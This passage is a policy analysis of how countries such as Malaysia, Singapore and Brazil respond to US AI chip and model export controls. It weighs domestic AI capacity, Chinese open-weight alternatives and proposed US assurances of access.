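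They admit that the danger is mostly in the future. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model. They cite no attack that succeeded because of the June withdrawal.

Governments make a similar argument. France's president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Five days after the June order, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty, a loose term for a country's control over the AI it uses. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, the reaction abroad was mainly alarm at an American "kill switch", with much less concern about misuse of the model.

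Inspections can raise objections about sovereignty. In 2009, opposition members walked out of India's parliament over an agreement that let American officials check on weapons India had bought. They said the agreement compromised India's sovereignty. The government answered that India would choose the time and place of each visit. That arrangement would work badly for AI chips, because an operator with a few weeks' notice could bring missing chips back before the inspection.

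Governments also resent where the United States ranks them. When BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission issued a joint statement of concern about its limits on some EU members. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Four months later BIS largely agreed. In a statement quoted by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, it said the rule would have undermined relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In November 2026 BIS nonetheless published a new list of five countries, with less explanation than it had given for the tiers.

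### How the listed countries answered

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice from anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ships them through the country. BIS still listed Malaysia sixteen months later, so the permit requirement brought Malaysia no visible benefit.

The permit also covers only chips leaving Malaysia, so the authorities can't use it to find out who brought chips in. This is probably why the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had to ask Washington for a list of importers. Malaysia has ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do business with Megaspeed or the six other firms BIS blacklisted with it, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

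Malaysia has a lot to lose, since investment in its data centers has reached nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS announced the November rule, Johari told operators to obey it and asked Washington to explain how it applies to services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

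On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He accepted that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States. The November rule concerns chips in data centers, so it is unclear how much of it he meant to accept. But he said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

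Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to get around them and can arrange checks on how companies there use their chips. BIS had already inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025 with Singapore's help (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). It blacklisted the company seventeen months later. Either the inspection settled little or Washington was slow to act on it, but Singapore's government was not the obstacle in either case.

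Wong seemed fairly unconcerned about the trade at stake. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, but companies there used only 1 percent of the chips, according to 2025 statistics. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. He was more concerned about chips for local users, and the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for them.

Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effects the day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz points out that the rule requires licenses and is not an embargo, though it could affect the private data centers Brazil is trying to attract through its Redata program.

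### Building capacity at home

A government that wants to avoid American terms altogether can try to build its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any country except the United States and China can do this at the frontier. They cite a CNAS index in which those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and made all of the top fifty models. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

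Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, while one American cluster, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. The European sites will also run on imported chips, so they would need US approval if Washington extended its license requirements to Europe.

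Keeping up is harder than catching up once. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that could just afford one today would need this much more in two years:

3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 12 times the budget

However, the computing power needed to match an existing model halves about every eight months as algorithms improve, so after two years it takes an eighth as much. A determined government can therefore have a model as capable as the best ones from a year or two ago. That is good enough for much government work, but it may not be for defense against attackers with newer models.

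### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several cheaper protections instead of pursuing frontier AI. The table gives their cost estimates and adds, in the last column, what each measure leaves exposed.

| Measure | Rough cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access, with published criteria, consultation and exemptions for allies | Not estimated | Washington may not keep them |
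| Domestic machines that run open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Supply of American chips |
| Open models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million per model | The next version of the open model |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Emigration to better-paid jobs |
| Data centers shared with neighbors | Not estimated | Disputes among the members |
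| Ordinary cybersecurity | Not estimated | Attacks on flaws nobody has found yet |

An organization that followed their advice would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the two countries that produce frontier models. It would also keep the weights of an open model on its own machines and regularly practice switching to it. A withdrawal like the one in June would then slow or degrade its work but not stop it.

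The advice to use both American and Chinese suppliers may be hard to follow. Washington made G42 give up its Chinese partners in return for chips, and other governments could face the same demand. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models as well. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest that countries keep copies of any weights they have lawfully obtained, since a download site can close as suddenly as an American service.

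Satellite navigation is the best evidence for the view that allies will pay for independence from American technology. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But Europe's Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, and most phones now use it together with GPS. If AI follows the same course, host countries are more likely to build their own systems gradually than to abandon American ones suddenly.

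### Chips: almost nowhere else to go

Indirect evidence suggests that China can spare very few AI chips for export, though it does not publish a figure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The next month Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand an older Ascend chip in quantities in the low thousands, and had not closed a deal. By comparison, the UAE's agreement with Washington reportedly allowed it 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

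Those figures are more than a year old, and Huawei has probably increased its output since. But Chinese developers are still short of computing power themselves. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put the country roughly two years behind the United States because of that shortage. ByteDance is renting Nvidia chips in Norway, probably because it can't get enough good ones at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China makes 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as America in 2026.

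Malaysia came close to trying another supplier in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the statement a day later.

Buying Huawei's Ascend chips would not free a country from American law either. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the required permission, so anyone who uses them may be violating the EAR. A data center operator that also uses Nvidia chips could not ignore the warning, though a company that needs nothing from America could. Buying from designers in Europe, Japan or South Korea would not avoid American law, because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all of their most advanced chips too.

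### Models: a narrower gap

A foreign customer can replace an American model much more easily. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers in both countries have since released stronger models, and the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the best American ones.

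The gap was wider in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. The British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 together, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws it used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
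| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got these results. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone who wants help breaking into a network might therefore get more from Kimi K3 than from Fable as Anthropic sells it. But a hospital that wants the best defense is worse off with Kimi K3, though the next open model may change that.

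An open model also needs hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips. At the $50,000 a chip assumed earlier for smuggled Nvidia hardware, a minimal installation would cost:

64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

A ministry could afford that, though serving a whole country would take many such installations. In Brazil or Thailand, the chips would now normally require an American license. The hedge against losing American models therefore depends on continued access to American chips, unless a smaller model is enough.

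Beijing could restrict Chinese models too. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). CNAS (2026) notes that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options that went as far as barring public release. Beijing has since announced draft controls. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China. A foreign government would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but it might never get the next version.

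Lawfare, a website on law and national security, compares Chinese open-weight models with the subsidized telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is strongest where a country also buys Chinese cloud services and engineering support, and weaker for a university that runs downloaded models on its own machines, because it doesn't need a Chinese company to maintain them.

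### Do conditions cause buyers to switch?

Buyers are turning to Chinese models, but the documented cases rarely show that American conditions were the reason. Singapore's national AI program built earlier versions of its SEA-LION language model on models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, apparently because Qwen handled Asian languages well. No American rule had stopped the program from using Meta's or Google's models.

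The UAE shows that a buyer of American AI technology can still use Chinese technology. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42 had given up its Chinese hardware partners by then, but the American terms evidently still allowed it to use a Chinese model.

The June order quickly prompted sales pitches. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released a new open model the next day and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own Qwen-based model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to American policy. The marketing surely was, but two days is too short to adapt and test a model, so the order can explain at most when Rio released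 its model.

American companies have moved to open models as well. In a survey of startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly half of respondents ran most of their working systems on open-weight models. Export conditions do not restrict these companies, which suggests that price and control over the software explain much of the shift. Foreign buyers have the same motives, and American export conditions give them another reason to choose open models.

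In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users toward smugglers, offshore providers and models that nobody monitors. His evidence includes the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. Both show that people evade outright bans, but they are weaker evidence of how a Brazilian bank would respond when it can get a license by completing the required forms.

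The most convincing evidence of switching would be a buyer that rejected or failed to meet American terms and then bought a Chinese system of similar size. No such case involving chips is public. The true number may not be zero, though, since a company that never applied because it expected a refusal would leave no record. Deployment would be a better measure than announcements, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to look closely at which Chinese models organizations deploy.

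### Offers meant to ease the conflict

CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that at least two American providers offer confidential computing, a form of encryption, in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud service, so CNAS proposes that Washington subsidize it for sensitive work such as health and finance. Confidential computing addresses a ministry's fear that American officials will read its files, but not its fear that they will cut off its service, and it makes the customer harder to supervise.

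In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French data would never reach American authorities without French consent. One response is to have a local company run the cloud service. S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in France with its own staff. American officials would find it harder to give orders to S3NS than to Google, but S3NS still relies on Google for updates and on American chips.

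Keeping all data and computing in one country can also be dangerous. In 2021, a fire at a French provider's site in Strasbourg destroyed customers' data that had no backup elsewhere. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE, Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited Amazon's ability to move work abroad. CNAS would therefore reserve local hosting for the most sensitive tasks. That seems sensible, but a government that fears a cutoff may still prefer to host more locally despite these risks.

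CNAS wants the American AI Exports Program to offer American open-weight models to governments that insist on running their own copy, after testing the models for dangerous abilities. Unlike the other offers in this section, Washington could not later revoke this one, so developers would presumably hold back the models that defenders most want.

British officials helped test Fable before its release, and their institute examined Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. This testing gives a host country its own evidence about a model's risks, but Britain still had no say in June, when British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

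The United States could offer "assured access", a promise of continued access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. According to the Stanford memo, few governments are likely to trust this promise, and the bargain would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even these countries may be able to use that leverage only once before American companies find another source. The memo also says that safety commitments about catastrophic risks mean little to governments more worried about jobs and development.

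Woodward and Rogoyski would make such a promise more credible with advance consultation and remedies for customers who lose service. Neither would protect customers much if it existed only in a BIS regulation, because BIS can change its regulations without asking for public comment and is largely shielded from lawsuits over them. A guarantee that buyers could rely on when planning would probably require an act of Congress.
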